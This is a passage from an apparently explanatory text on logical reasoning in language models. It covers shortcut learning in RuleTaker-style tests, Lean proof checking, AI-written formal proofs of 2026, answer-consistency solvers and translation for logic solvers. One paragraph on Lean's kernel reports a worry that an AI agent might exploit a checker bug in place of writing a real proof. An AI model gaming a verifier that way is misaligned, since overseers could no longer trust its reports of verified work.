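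Tafjord and colleagues also tried to verify the single-pass derivations by giving the network each step as a separate question. At depth 5, only 13.8% of the questions had a derivation that was correct and passed this test. Derivations from the step-by-step version pass automatically, because the network produced each step individually. They accurately record how the network reached its answer, but their steps can still be invalid.

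### High scores on one sample and failure on another

RuleTaker's results at unseen depths depended on test texts coming from the same kind of random generator as the training texts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, changed the generator. They used propositional rules without negation, such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and questions of depth 0 to 6. Each problem used 5 to 30 adjectives whose ordinary meanings played no role. They trained BERT, a transformer from 2018, to answer true or false in a single pass.

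They generated problems in two ways. Suppose the adjectives are A to F. In the rule-first method, the program might pick the facts B and C and the rules "if A and B, then D", "if B, then E" and "if B and C, then F". It then works out that E and F are true and that A and D do not follow. In the label-first method, the program first decides that B, C, E and F are true and A and D are false, and then picks facts and rules that agree with those labels. Either method can generate every possible problem, so a network that had learned the logic should do equally well on both.

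| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of problem at once restored near-perfect scores on both. Zhang and colleagues then changed the label-first method slightly, so that problems tended to have more alternative derivations, and accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2%.

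Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT was large enough to solve these problems. They set its weights by hand, much as McCulloch and Pitts had wired cells to compute formulas. The first layer reads the text, and each later layer applies the rules once more to whatever is already known to be true. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, so a correct set of weights existed, but training on examples had settled on a different one.

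### Why counting rules can replace reasoning

In problems without negation, an extra rule can add conclusions but never remove one, so the answer to a question is more likely to be "true" when the text has more rules. In the rule-first sample, "true" was the right answer for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A network that only counted rules could therefore answer more than 90% of the 80-rule problems correctly.

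To test whether BERT used this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced sample in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not help predict the answer. On its depth-6 problems, the original network's accuracy was 88.3%, down from 95.5%. A network trained on the balanced sample reached 94.4% on those problems and 68.1% on depth-6 label-first problems, where the original scored 57.3%. Removing one shortcut therefore helped, but most of the failure remained.

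Other shortcuts include the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and they are stronger in combination. In the rule-first sample, the answer was "true" for 90.8% of the problems with 15 facts. Among those whose rules also had a certain average length, it was "true" for 97.5%, and among those that also had exactly 58 rules, for 99.1%. To balance this last group, a program has to discard "true" problems until half of those left are "false". Since only 0.9% are "false", it has to start with about 0.5/0.009, or 56, times as many problems as it keeps. Other combinations may be even more lopsided, and nobody can list them all.

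These clues differ in strength between the samples, so a network that relies on them loses accuracy when the sample changes, whereas a sound inference rule has the same effect in every sample.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the same problem affects other networks, since the clues come from the logic itself and not from a careless choice of data. But they tested only BERT, which wrote no derivation steps. The number of rules helps a model much less when it has to write the next step, because that number does not indicate which conclusion comes next.

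Random problems also tend to be easy. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that RuleTaker's language can express any 3SAT problem. Solving a 3SAT problem means deciding whether some truth assignment satisfies a long list of conditions, each with three alternatives, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. The paper therefore builds its harder rule sets from random 3SAT problems.

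### Training on a full set of inference rules

One response to these failures was to broaden the training. RuleTaker's derivations all have the same form, in which a rule's conditions hold and its conclusion follows. Many valid arguments don't fit this form. Suppose a text says that Rex is a dog or a wolf, that every dog is an animal and that every wolf is an animal. A derivation that Rex is an animal has to consider cases:

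1. Rex is a dog or a wolf, a premise.
2. Suppose Rex is a dog. Every dog is an animal, so Rex is an animal.
3. Suppose Rex is a wolf. Every wolf is an animal, so Rex is an animal.
4. Rex is an animal, from lines 1 to 3, because one of the two cases must hold.

A model that knows only RuleTaker's kind of step can't begin, because the text states neither condition as a fact.

From 2023, Terufumi Morishita and colleagues at Hitachi released training sets called Formal Logic Deduction, which use a complete set of standard inference rules for first-order logic. Chains of these rules can reach every conclusion that the premises entail. The group's program builds random derivations from the rules, adds irrelevant facts and fills the formulas with arbitrary words, so that models cannot rely on general knowledge. The group found that this training also improved language models' results on other reasoning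 tests.

A full set of rules addresses one weakness of RuleTaker, whose training omits some kinds of step. But a random generator still has to choose how many premises to include and which rules to combine, and those choices can leave statistical clues to the answer. A model can also write an incorrect argument by cases after training on thousands of correct ones.

### Checking each step with a program

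The other response leaves the model as it is and uses a program to check its steps. A derivation can look formal and still be wrong:

1. ∀x (Dog(x) → Animal(x)), a premise.
2. Animal(tom), a premise.
3. Dog(tom) → Animal(tom), from line 1.
4. Dog(tom), from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.

This derivation has the same layout as the one showing that Rex is an animal, and it names a real inference rule. But applying modus ponens to line 3 also requires Dog(tom), which no earlier line states. A checker detects this by comparing the lines symbol by symbol, and it rejects line 4. It must also confirm that the problem supplies every premise and that the last line is the statement to be proved. Otherwise a model could add a convenient premise or prove something easier.

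Checking matters more as derivations get longer. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. The probability that a 100-step derivation is correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With a checker, the model can try again whenever a step fails. Even if only one attempt in ten is valid, the probability of at least one valid step in 50 attempts is above 0.99. The model may still never finish, because valid steps may not lead to the conclusion, but its mistakes only take extra time and do not end up in the derivation.

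Here the model still does the search, whereas other systems translate the text into formulas and leave the whole inference to a solver. In both designs the program needs formulas, because no program can reliably confirm a step in free English, where the words do not determine exactly which formula they stand for.

### Lean and its kernel

The most widely used step checkers in mathematics are proof assistants, which are programs in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. One of them is Lean, whose logic is richer than first-order logic. First-order quantifiers range only over objects, so a first-order theory of the whole numbers needs a separate axiom of induction for each property. Lean can also quantify over properties, so a single statement is enough:

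∀P ((P(0) ∧ ∀n (P(n) → P(n + 1))) → ∀n P(n))

In words, if 0 has a property, and each number passes it on to the next, then every number has it.

In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type "whole number", for example. A statement is itself a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. The Rex derivation looks like this:

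```
theorem rex_is_animal (Thing : Type) (Dog Animal : Thing → Prop) (rex : Thing)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Dog x → Animal x) (h2 : Dog rex) : Animal rex :=
  h1 rex h2
```

Here `h1` is a proof that every dog is an animal, and `h2` is a proof that Rex is a dog. Applying `h1` to `rex` gives a proof that if Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal. Applying that to `h2` gives a proof that Rex is an animal, which is the statement after the last colon. If `h2` were a proof of something else, the types would not match and Lean would reject the last line.

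A small part of Lean, the kernel, makes the final check. Language models and Lean's automated tools may make any number of mistakes while they search, because whatever they produce must pass the kernel. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the program that wrote a proof, even if the proof is a million lines long. If the kernel works correctly, every theorem it accepts follows from Lean's axioms and any others that the proof uses. Lean can list those axioms, and readers need to check the list because an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom or leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`.

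Lean's kernel is itself a program and can have bugs, so the claim on Lean's website that it "guarantees absolute correctness" is too strong. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers have long advised users to export important proofs and run them through several independently written checkers. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others.

This advice became more urgent in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs and briefly found many more in the kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to. Developers responded by writing more checkers, 36 of which now take part in a public comparison. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. That proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation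 of mathematics, so the remaining trust is in something mathematicians already accept.

### Research proofs in 2026

A language model paired with a proof checker can find proofs that no person has found. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) ran such a system on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It settled 9 of the Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of the conjectures. A simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

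AlphaProof Nexus's coverage was 2.5% on the Erdős problems and 8.9% on the conjectures. That is not far above the 1.9% that Bos reported for Nutcracker, but about one in nine of Nutcracker's proofs was wrong. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* says that a computer verified every AlphaProof Nexus proof.

Progress was fast over the rest of the year. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days in August. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but in ordinary mathematical prose. By September, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers working on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow were using Lean proofs to establish priority before writing up their results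 in readable form.

On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof had passed four checks:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had examined it.
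2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Someone could give a different theorem the same name, so volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. Several checkers accept the proof, including Lean's kernel and con-leche.

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to process the full proof, which Alpöge and Claude had worked on for months.

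The checks show that the theorem is true but not why. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis in ordinary prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. A reader could follow its arguments but would have had to check them all to be sure of the result.

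Google DeepMind's two number theory papers of December 2, 2026 give proofs that mathematicians can read. They concern class groups, which measure how far certain number systems are from having unique factorisation into primes. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that the first paper proves one of the conjecture's predictions from the 1980s. The paper shows that the average size of the 5-torsion, one part of the class group, approaches 2 for the imaginary quadratic fields, a family of number systems. The second paper implies that the size of the class group is divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields. Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proofs under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Lean verified the main theorems of both papers without extra axioms.

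### Why the statement has to be formal first

A checker tests a proof against a formal statement, so someone has to write that statement correctly. This has been done for the Riemann hypothesis, although no proof is known. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the version in Mathlib. The zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. The hypothesis is that every s at which the function is zero has a real part of one half, apart from s = −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's statement also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value, because a function in Lean must return something for every input.

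A specialist can read this formula in a minute, but checking the definition of the zeta function behind it takes longer. Many specialists did so, and the result applied to all 17 million lines of the proof. Without that work, a checked proof would have meant little. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalised it without "greater than 2", a proof-search program could disprove the formula by showing that 2 is not the sum of two primes. Every checker would accept the disproof, but the real conjecture would remain open.

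Mathematics also has fixed premises. Every theorem in Mathlib rests on the same few axioms, and every term has an exact definition. RuleTaker's texts have a similar advantage. A program wrote the formulas first and then the English, so the correct translation of each sentence is already known.

For most questions in ordinary language, no library contains the premises as formulas, and no group of experts has agreed on what the terms mean. If a tenant asks whether a lease allows a dog, someone has to decide what "pet" means in that lease and write new premises and a new conclusion for that one question. Checking those formulas may take as much work as answering the question directly. A language model can write them, but if it misreads a clause, the kernel will check the proof against premises that misstate the lease.

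## Making a language model's answers agree with one another, from 2021

A program can check a model's answers for contradictions by treating each yes-or-no answer as a single variable in propositional logic and applying rules that link the variables. It doesn't need to translate the sentences into first-order formulas. From 2021, researchers used such rules to correct a model's answers, and later to train the model itself. Both approaches improved answers to simple questions about animals and plants, but a model that answers no to almost every question can also score high on the usual measure of consistency.

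### Answers and rules with weights

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a memory to Macaw, the model that had contradicted itself about sparrows. The memory stores each sentence Macaw is asked about, such as "a poodle is a dog", with Macaw's answer and a weight between 0 and 1 for its confidence. Kassner and colleagues call each of these records a belief.

Each rule also has a weight, which might be 0.8 for "If X is a dog, then X has a tail." The program substitutes every animal and plant in the test for X. The researchers took 1,836 such rules from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and added 388 pairs of classes that exclude each other, such as dogs and birds.

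All of these rules hold if every answer is "no", because an "if ... then" rule is broken only when its "if" part is true. To discourage that solution, Kassner and colleagues added weaker rules in the opposite direction, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or ...", with a list of everything that has a tail.

An ordinary SAT solver looks for a truth assignment that satisfies every formula. When none exists, a weighted MaxSAT solver finds the assignment for which the violated formulas have the smallest total weight. BeliefBank gives the solver both the rules and Macaw's answers as formulas. It weights each answer by Macaw's confidence in it, so changing an answer Macaw was more confident in adds more to the total.

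### Changing the cheapest set of answers

In one of the tests, Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose it gave these three answers (the weights are invented):

- "A pine is a tree": yes, 0.8.
- "A pine is a plant": yes, 0.6.
- "A pine is a vertebrate": yes, 0.7.

The rules are "if tree, then plant", with weight 0.9, and "if plant, then not vertebrate", with weight 1.0. The table shows the four possibilities with the lowest penalties.

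| Answers changed to "no" | Cost of the changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Plant and tree | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The solver therefore changes "vertebrate" to "no", which is correct. Without the answer about trees, it would have changed "plant" instead, with a penalty of 0.6. A wrong answer usually conflicts with more of the other answers than a right one does, so the method works better when there are more related questions.

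The same arithmetic can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked these traits to cats, and together they outweighed the strong rule that a rat is not a cat, so the solver reversed Macaw's answer.

On 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, the solver raised Macaw's consistency from 0.725 to 0.960 and its F1 for "yes" answers from 0.693 to 0.858. Most of Macaw's mistakes were false "yes" answers, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". Without the solver, Macaw accepted about 98% of true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Rules about which classes exclude each other are well suited to correcting this kind of error. A few violations remained because all the rules are soft.

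Kassner and colleagues also tried adding Macaw's earlier answers to new questions. Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but no when the question began with the statement that swallows are not fish. Combining this method with the solver gave an F1 of 0.866, slightly higher than the solver alone. The added answers can also spread errors. When a question included Macaw's wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, the model answered that a poodle is not a dog.

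### Finding the links automatically

BeliefBank works only where someone has already collected the rules. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, used a second network to find the links. Their system, ConCoRD, works in four steps:

1. The original model proposes one or more answers to each question, with a probability for each.
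2. A small network turns each question and answer into a statement, such as "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan".
3. Another network compares the statements in pairs and estimates whether one entails or contradicts the other. It learned this from examples of textual entailment, the task that Bos had attempted with a theorem prover.
4. A MaxSAT solver picks exactly one answer to each question.

Each possible selection has a score. Selecting an answer with probability p multiplies the score by the answer's odds, p/(1 − p), and breaking a link with probability r multiplies it by 1 − r. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum that a MaxSAT solver requires. The designer also sets how much to trust the links compared with the original answers.

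Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to Tbilisi and 0.4 to Kabul as the capital of Afghanistan, and 0.8 to Tbilisi and 0.2 to Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. The second network estimates a 0.9 probability that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both. Answering Tbilisi to both questions scores 1.5 × 4 × 0.1, or 0.6, while answering Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia scores 0.67 × 4, or about 2.7. The more confident answer about Georgia therefore corrects the answer about Afghanistan to Kabul.

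On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. Macaw's starting scores were higher here than in Kassner and colleagues' test, so the two systems' gains are not directly comparable.

Mitchell and colleagues also replaced the estimated links with the hand-collected rules that they used to measure consistency. Consistency rose further, to 0.934, but F1 fell to 0.862, possibly because many of the rules describe what is typical and have exceptions.

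ConCoRD also works on questions about photographs, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" It raised one model's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and another's from 78.4% to 80.4%. In this test it could choose only between each model's two most likely answers to a question. Always choosing the better answer would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so ConCoRD achieved less than a third of the possible improvement for the first model and about a fifth for the second.

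Kassner and others later built REFLEX, described in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023). The model's own answers provide both the statements and the rules that connect them to the candidate answers, forming a "belief graph". A MaxSAT solver changes answers to minimize a total penalty, and REFLEX discards every rule that still conflicts with the new answers. The remaining graph is always consistent, but partly because REFLEX removed the conflicting rules. If the solution with the lowest penalty were that a pine is a tree but not a plant, REFLEX would drop the rule that trees are plants, and the graph would count as consistent.

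None of these solvers changes the model. A solver can make the answers it receives agree, but the model's answer to a later question may contradict them.

### Putting the rules into training

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained models, which they call LoCo-LMs, on the rules so that they would need no solver when answering. The training uses the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues, −log Z, where Z is the probability that the answers obey the rule. They compute Z from the probability that the model answers "yes" to each question.

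Suppose the rule is "if flower, then mortal", and the model gives 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal". Z is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37. As with the self-driving car's rule, training could raise Z by changing the correct answer, here by lowering the probability the model gives to "a daffodil is a flower".

Calanzone and colleagues therefore combine each rule with a known fact, so the formula becomes (flower → mortal) ∧ flower. It is satisfied only when both answers are "yes", which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Training can now reduce the loss only by raising the two probabilities. When the "if" part is known to be false, as in "a computer is a bird", the combined formula requires a "no" to that statement but leaves open whether a computer can fly. The rules in effect produce extra labels, because each true fact that matches a rule gives the model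 a second true fact to learn.

Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and tested it on BeliefBank's 85 animals and plants. The training labels left out all facts that appear only as conclusions of rules, so the model had to learn these from the rules. Macaw's consistency rose from 0.83 to 0.99 and its F1 from 0.81 to 0.96, compared with 0.91 on both for ConCoRD. They suggest that the training carried over because the new animals and plants resemble those in the training set.

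The advantage of training with rules shrank as labels became more plentiful. When training included 75% of all the facts about the seven things, conclusions among them, both methods reached a consistency of 0.98, and F1 was 0.97 without rules and 0.95 with them.

### A score that rewards saying no

Calanzone and colleagues also trained Macaw on the same facts without the rules. About 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. Its F1 was 0.03, but its consistency was 0.72, not far below the original model's 0.83.

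The explanation lies in the formula, which Kassner and colleagues adapted from earlier work and which ConCoRD and LoCo-LMs also use:

consistency = 1 − (accepted "if" parts whose conclusion the model denies) / (all accepted "if" parts)

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the "if" parts of 400 rules but "no" to the conclusions of 40 of them. Its consistency is 0.90. Another model answers "yes" only to "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is an animal". Only one rule applies to it, and its answers satisfy that rule, so it scores 1.00 even though it answers "no" to almost every true statement. For a model that always answers "no", the formula divides zero by zero.

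Counting every rule would not help, because a rule also holds whenever the model denies its "if" part. Answers chosen by coin flip obey an "if ... then" rule three times in four. Richardson and colleagues correct for this with the score (Z − Z₀)/(1 − Z₀), where Z is the probability that the model's answers obey the rule and Z₀ is the same probability for coin flips. Coin flips then score 0, and a model that always obeys the rule scores 1. But a model that is certain every statement is false, or certain every statement is true, also scores 1, because it obeys every "if ... then" rule.

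Pairing each statement with its negation avoids this problem, because a model that gives the same answer to everything gets every pair wrong. F1 also helps if the test contains both true and false statements, since a model then has to tell them apart.

### Larger models and other rules

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) applies the method to Meta's Llama 2 language models and includes negation in the tests. Even the 70-billion-parameter version answered "true" to both "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism". The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version in several ways, and the table gives its scores on the 85 animals and plants. The last column is the share of statements for which the model gave opposite answers to the statement and its negation.

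| Model | F1 on facts | Consistency on "if ... then" rules | Opposite answers to negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no extra training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 70B, no extra training | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 7B, facts only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 7B, negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 7B, facts and "if ... then" rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 7B, all of these rules together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

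The model trained on facts and "if ... then" rules scored nearly perfectly on what it was trained on, but it answered 99% of the negation pairs as if the word "not" were missing. Training on all the rules together corrected most of this but lowered F1 from 0.98 to 0.75. A newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored similarly after the combined training.

These figures are averages over four wordings of the answer options: true or false, yes or no, correct or incorrect, and right or wrong. Training used two of them, apparently the first two. The model trained only on negation gave opposite answers to 92% and 100% of the pairs with those wordings, but to 1% and 0% with the other two, so it had learned to handle negation only for particular answer words. The model trained on all the rules scored between 76% and 91% with all four wordings.

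Calanzone and colleagues also scored the reversed form of each rule ("if not an animal, then not a dog"), but those results are hard to interpret because the printed formula penalises some correct answers. If Tom is a cat, a model should reject "Tom is not an animal" and accept "Tom is not a dog", yet the formula penalises that combination.

The training partly carried over to other data. In one test, the researchers trained Llama 2 on properties of six broad classes, including dogs, mammals and boats, and asked it about 432 narrower classes within them. The trained model's F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.21 for the original model and 0.47 for the original model with two worked examples in its prompt. It gave opposite answers to only 42% of negation pairs, up from 26%.

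Another test used EntailmentBank, a collection of short scientific arguments. In one of them, melting is a phase change and phase changes do not alter mass, so melting ice keeps its mass. The model trained on facts and "if ... then" rules scored 0.98 for consistency without training on this collection, however many steps the argument had. The original model's score fell from 0.87 on one-step arguments to 0.63 on five-step ones.

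But every statement in that test is true, so a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 1.00. When the options were "yes" and "no", the trained model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none, and its other 78 replies were invalid. The result therefore does not show that the model followed the arguments. The model trained on all the rules, which sometimes answered "no", scored between 0.68 and 0.69, lower than the original model on one-step arguments.

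The combined training made the model less fluent, raising its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from 52.3 to 62.2. Calanzone and colleagues do not count this as harm, and training on facts alone raised perplexity to 116.9. Critics also say that training for logic makes models less sensitive to what speakers imply without saying. As with any training penalty, the method does not guarantee that a LoCo-LM obeys the rules afterwards.

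Newer and much larger models still contradict themselves, especially about negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) groups reworded versions of the same logic question into families. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no longer the company's latest model, was consistent on 86.6% of the families, and changing the prompt made no difference. With nested negation ("it is not the case that no ..."), the figure was 50%.

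One remedy is to ask about a statement and its negation together. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) does this for questions whose answer may be "true", "false" or "unknown". If a statement is true, its negation must be false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. When the model's two answers break these rules, the program prompts it further about what the premises entail. Without any training, this improved both models tested, mostly by replacing "unknown" with a definite answer where one existed.

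### Reasoning with the contradictions left in

The methods above try to remove contradictions because in classical logic a single contradiction entails every statement. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2025 paper, instead allows contradictions by using a logic in which they do not have this effect.

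In classical logic, a contradiction implies any conclusion, and the proof takes two steps. Take the premises "Valium is addictive" and "Valium is not addictive". The first implies that Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese. Since Valium is not addictive, the moon must be made of cheese. A paraconsistent logic can block this argument by allowing a statement to be both true and false. If "Valium is addictive" is both true and false, then "Valium is addictive or the moon is made of cheese" is true, and so is "Valium is not addictive". The claim about the moon can still be untrue, so the second step is invalid.

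To find out which statements have this status, the system asks a language model two separate questions about each one: whether it can verify the statement, and whether it can refute it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both ("glut") |
| No | No | Neither ("gap") |

Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's inference rules remain sound and complete when a language model supplies these values, because soundness and completeness already cover every possible assignment of values to the basic statements. The values must not change during the reasoning, so the system stores each one and reuses it. The researchers note that the theorem does not show whether the values are correct.

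They tested the verdicts on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half of the answers were right, and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to judge which ones. The system gave a definite verdict only when the model could verify or refute an answer but not both. On those items, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "true" and "false") was about 0.06 higher than when the same models answered "true" or "false" to every item. Coverage, the share of items given a definite verdict, fell by about 46 percentage points on average, and each verdict took roughly twice as long.

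The comparison favours the paired questions because the simple judgments also had to cover the hard items. On SimpleQA, the three larger models had a macro-F1 of 0.736 on the 58.4% of items they settled with paired questions, against 0.657 on all items with a simple verdict. If macro-F1 is close to accuracy, as it usually is on a balanced test, the share of all items judged correctly was about 43% with paired questions and about 66% with simple verdicts. A stricter test would let the simple judges skip their least certain items until both methods covered the same share. Allen and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the confidence scores this would require: language models' scores are often inaccurate.

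The paired questions separate two kinds of uncertainty, and how often each appears depends heavily on the model. On SimpleQA, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the answers and almost always did at least one. The Claude models did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%. A high rate of "both" may partly reflect a tendency to follow the prompt, whether the instruction is to find support or objections.

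The researchers also applied the system to medication safety. They wrote 28 rules about drug classes and 200 facts about individual drugs, and deliberately made some of the rules wrong. One of the wrong rules was that all benzodiazepines are non-addictive. Valium is a benzodiazepine, so the program derived that Valium is non-addictive. GPT-4o could not verify this and could refute it, so the system marked the statement as a contradiction and continued reasoning.

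In total, the program derived 712 new statements and found 92 contradictions. In 25 of these, the rules implied that an opioid was non-addictive, and in 11 they implied that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma. Each contradiction involved a particular drug and property, so a person could trace it to the faulty rule.

These contradictions are between the planted rules and GPT-4o's verdicts, not between two of GPT-4o's own answers. The test shows that the system can find errors when GPT-4o is right and the rule is wrong. It does not show how many errors the system would find in a real medical database, where some mistakes may be subtle enough that GPT-4o makes them too. If GPT-4o also classified a dangerous drug as safe, the system would find no contradiction. Even when it finds one, someone must decide whether the rule or GPT-4o is wrong.

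## Translating language for a logic solver, from 2023

The MaxSAT solvers that correct a model's answers cannot use the words inside a sentence, such as "every" or "some". From 2023, researchers prompted language models to translate whole problems into formulas and left the inference to a solver. Bos had divided the work in the same way but used a grammar to translate. A language model can handle many more kinds of sentence than a grammar, but nothing guarantees that its formulas match the text.

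### Dividing the work

Three groups published systems of this kind in 2023. All three put a few worked translations in the prompt and did no further training.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a different solver for each kind of problem. It sends logic programs to the Pyke engine, first-order formulas to the theorem prover Prover9, and puzzles about the order of objects to a constraint solver. Logic games from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT) go to Z3, Microsoft's solver for formulas that mix logic with numbers, lists and text. A final step turns the solver's output back into words, so that "convertible: 1" becomes "the convertible is the oldest".

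*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses Prover9 as its only solver. A model translates each problem ten times, Prover9 evaluates each translation it can parse, and the most common result becomes the answer.

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses only Z3, and its language model writes the formulas as Python code. The paper divides problem-solving into parsing the text, planning the steps and carrying them out. A model that reasons in ordinary language before answering, a method known as chain of thought, does all three. A model that writes a program parses and plans, and the computer carries out the steps. In SatLM, the model only parses. Suppose x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the question is the value of x − 2. A program would need the steps in order, such as adding the equations and halving the result. The SatLM model writes down the two equations and the expression x − 2, and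 Z3 finds that x is 2 and y is 1, so the answer is 0.

### One problem from start to finish

Pan and colleagues give an example that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, translated for Logic-LM. Here is the problem, slightly shortened: Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show. She downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that she does not download. Is *Black Mirror* popular?

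The model first chooses a signature, the list of names and predicates that its formulas may use. Here it contains the names karen and blackMirror and the predicates NetflixShow, Popular, BingeWatch and Download. It then writes the premises, in which ↔ stands for "if and only if":

1. ∀x ((NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x)) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
2. ∀x ((NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x)) ↔ Download(karen, x))
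3. NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)

The formula for the question is Popular(blackMirror). Prover9 tests whether the premises entail this formula and whether they entail its negation. For the second test, it assumes that *Black Mirror* is popular and looks for a contradiction. It rewrites every premise as alternatives joined by "or", then repeatedly combines two lines in which one contains a statement and the other its negation. This method is called resolution. Here it amounts to three steps:

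1. *Black Mirror* is a popular Netflix show, so Karen binge-watches it.
2. It is a Netflix show that she binge-watches, so she downloads it.
3. This contradicts the third premise.

The premises therefore entail that *Black Mirror* is not popular, so Logic-LM answers "false". It would answer "true" if they entailed that it is popular, and "uncertain" if they entailed neither.

The answer is right, but GPT-4's second formula, unlike the text, implies that everything Karen downloads is a Netflix show. If the text added that she downloads a podcast, Prover9 could prove that the podcast is a Netflix show. A better translation is ∀x (NetflixShow(x) → (BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))). The mistake does not affect the answer here because the proof does not use that part of the formula.

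### One wrong quantifier

Suppose the model writes "there is" instead of "for all" in the first premise:

∃x ((NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x)) → BingeWatch(karen, x))

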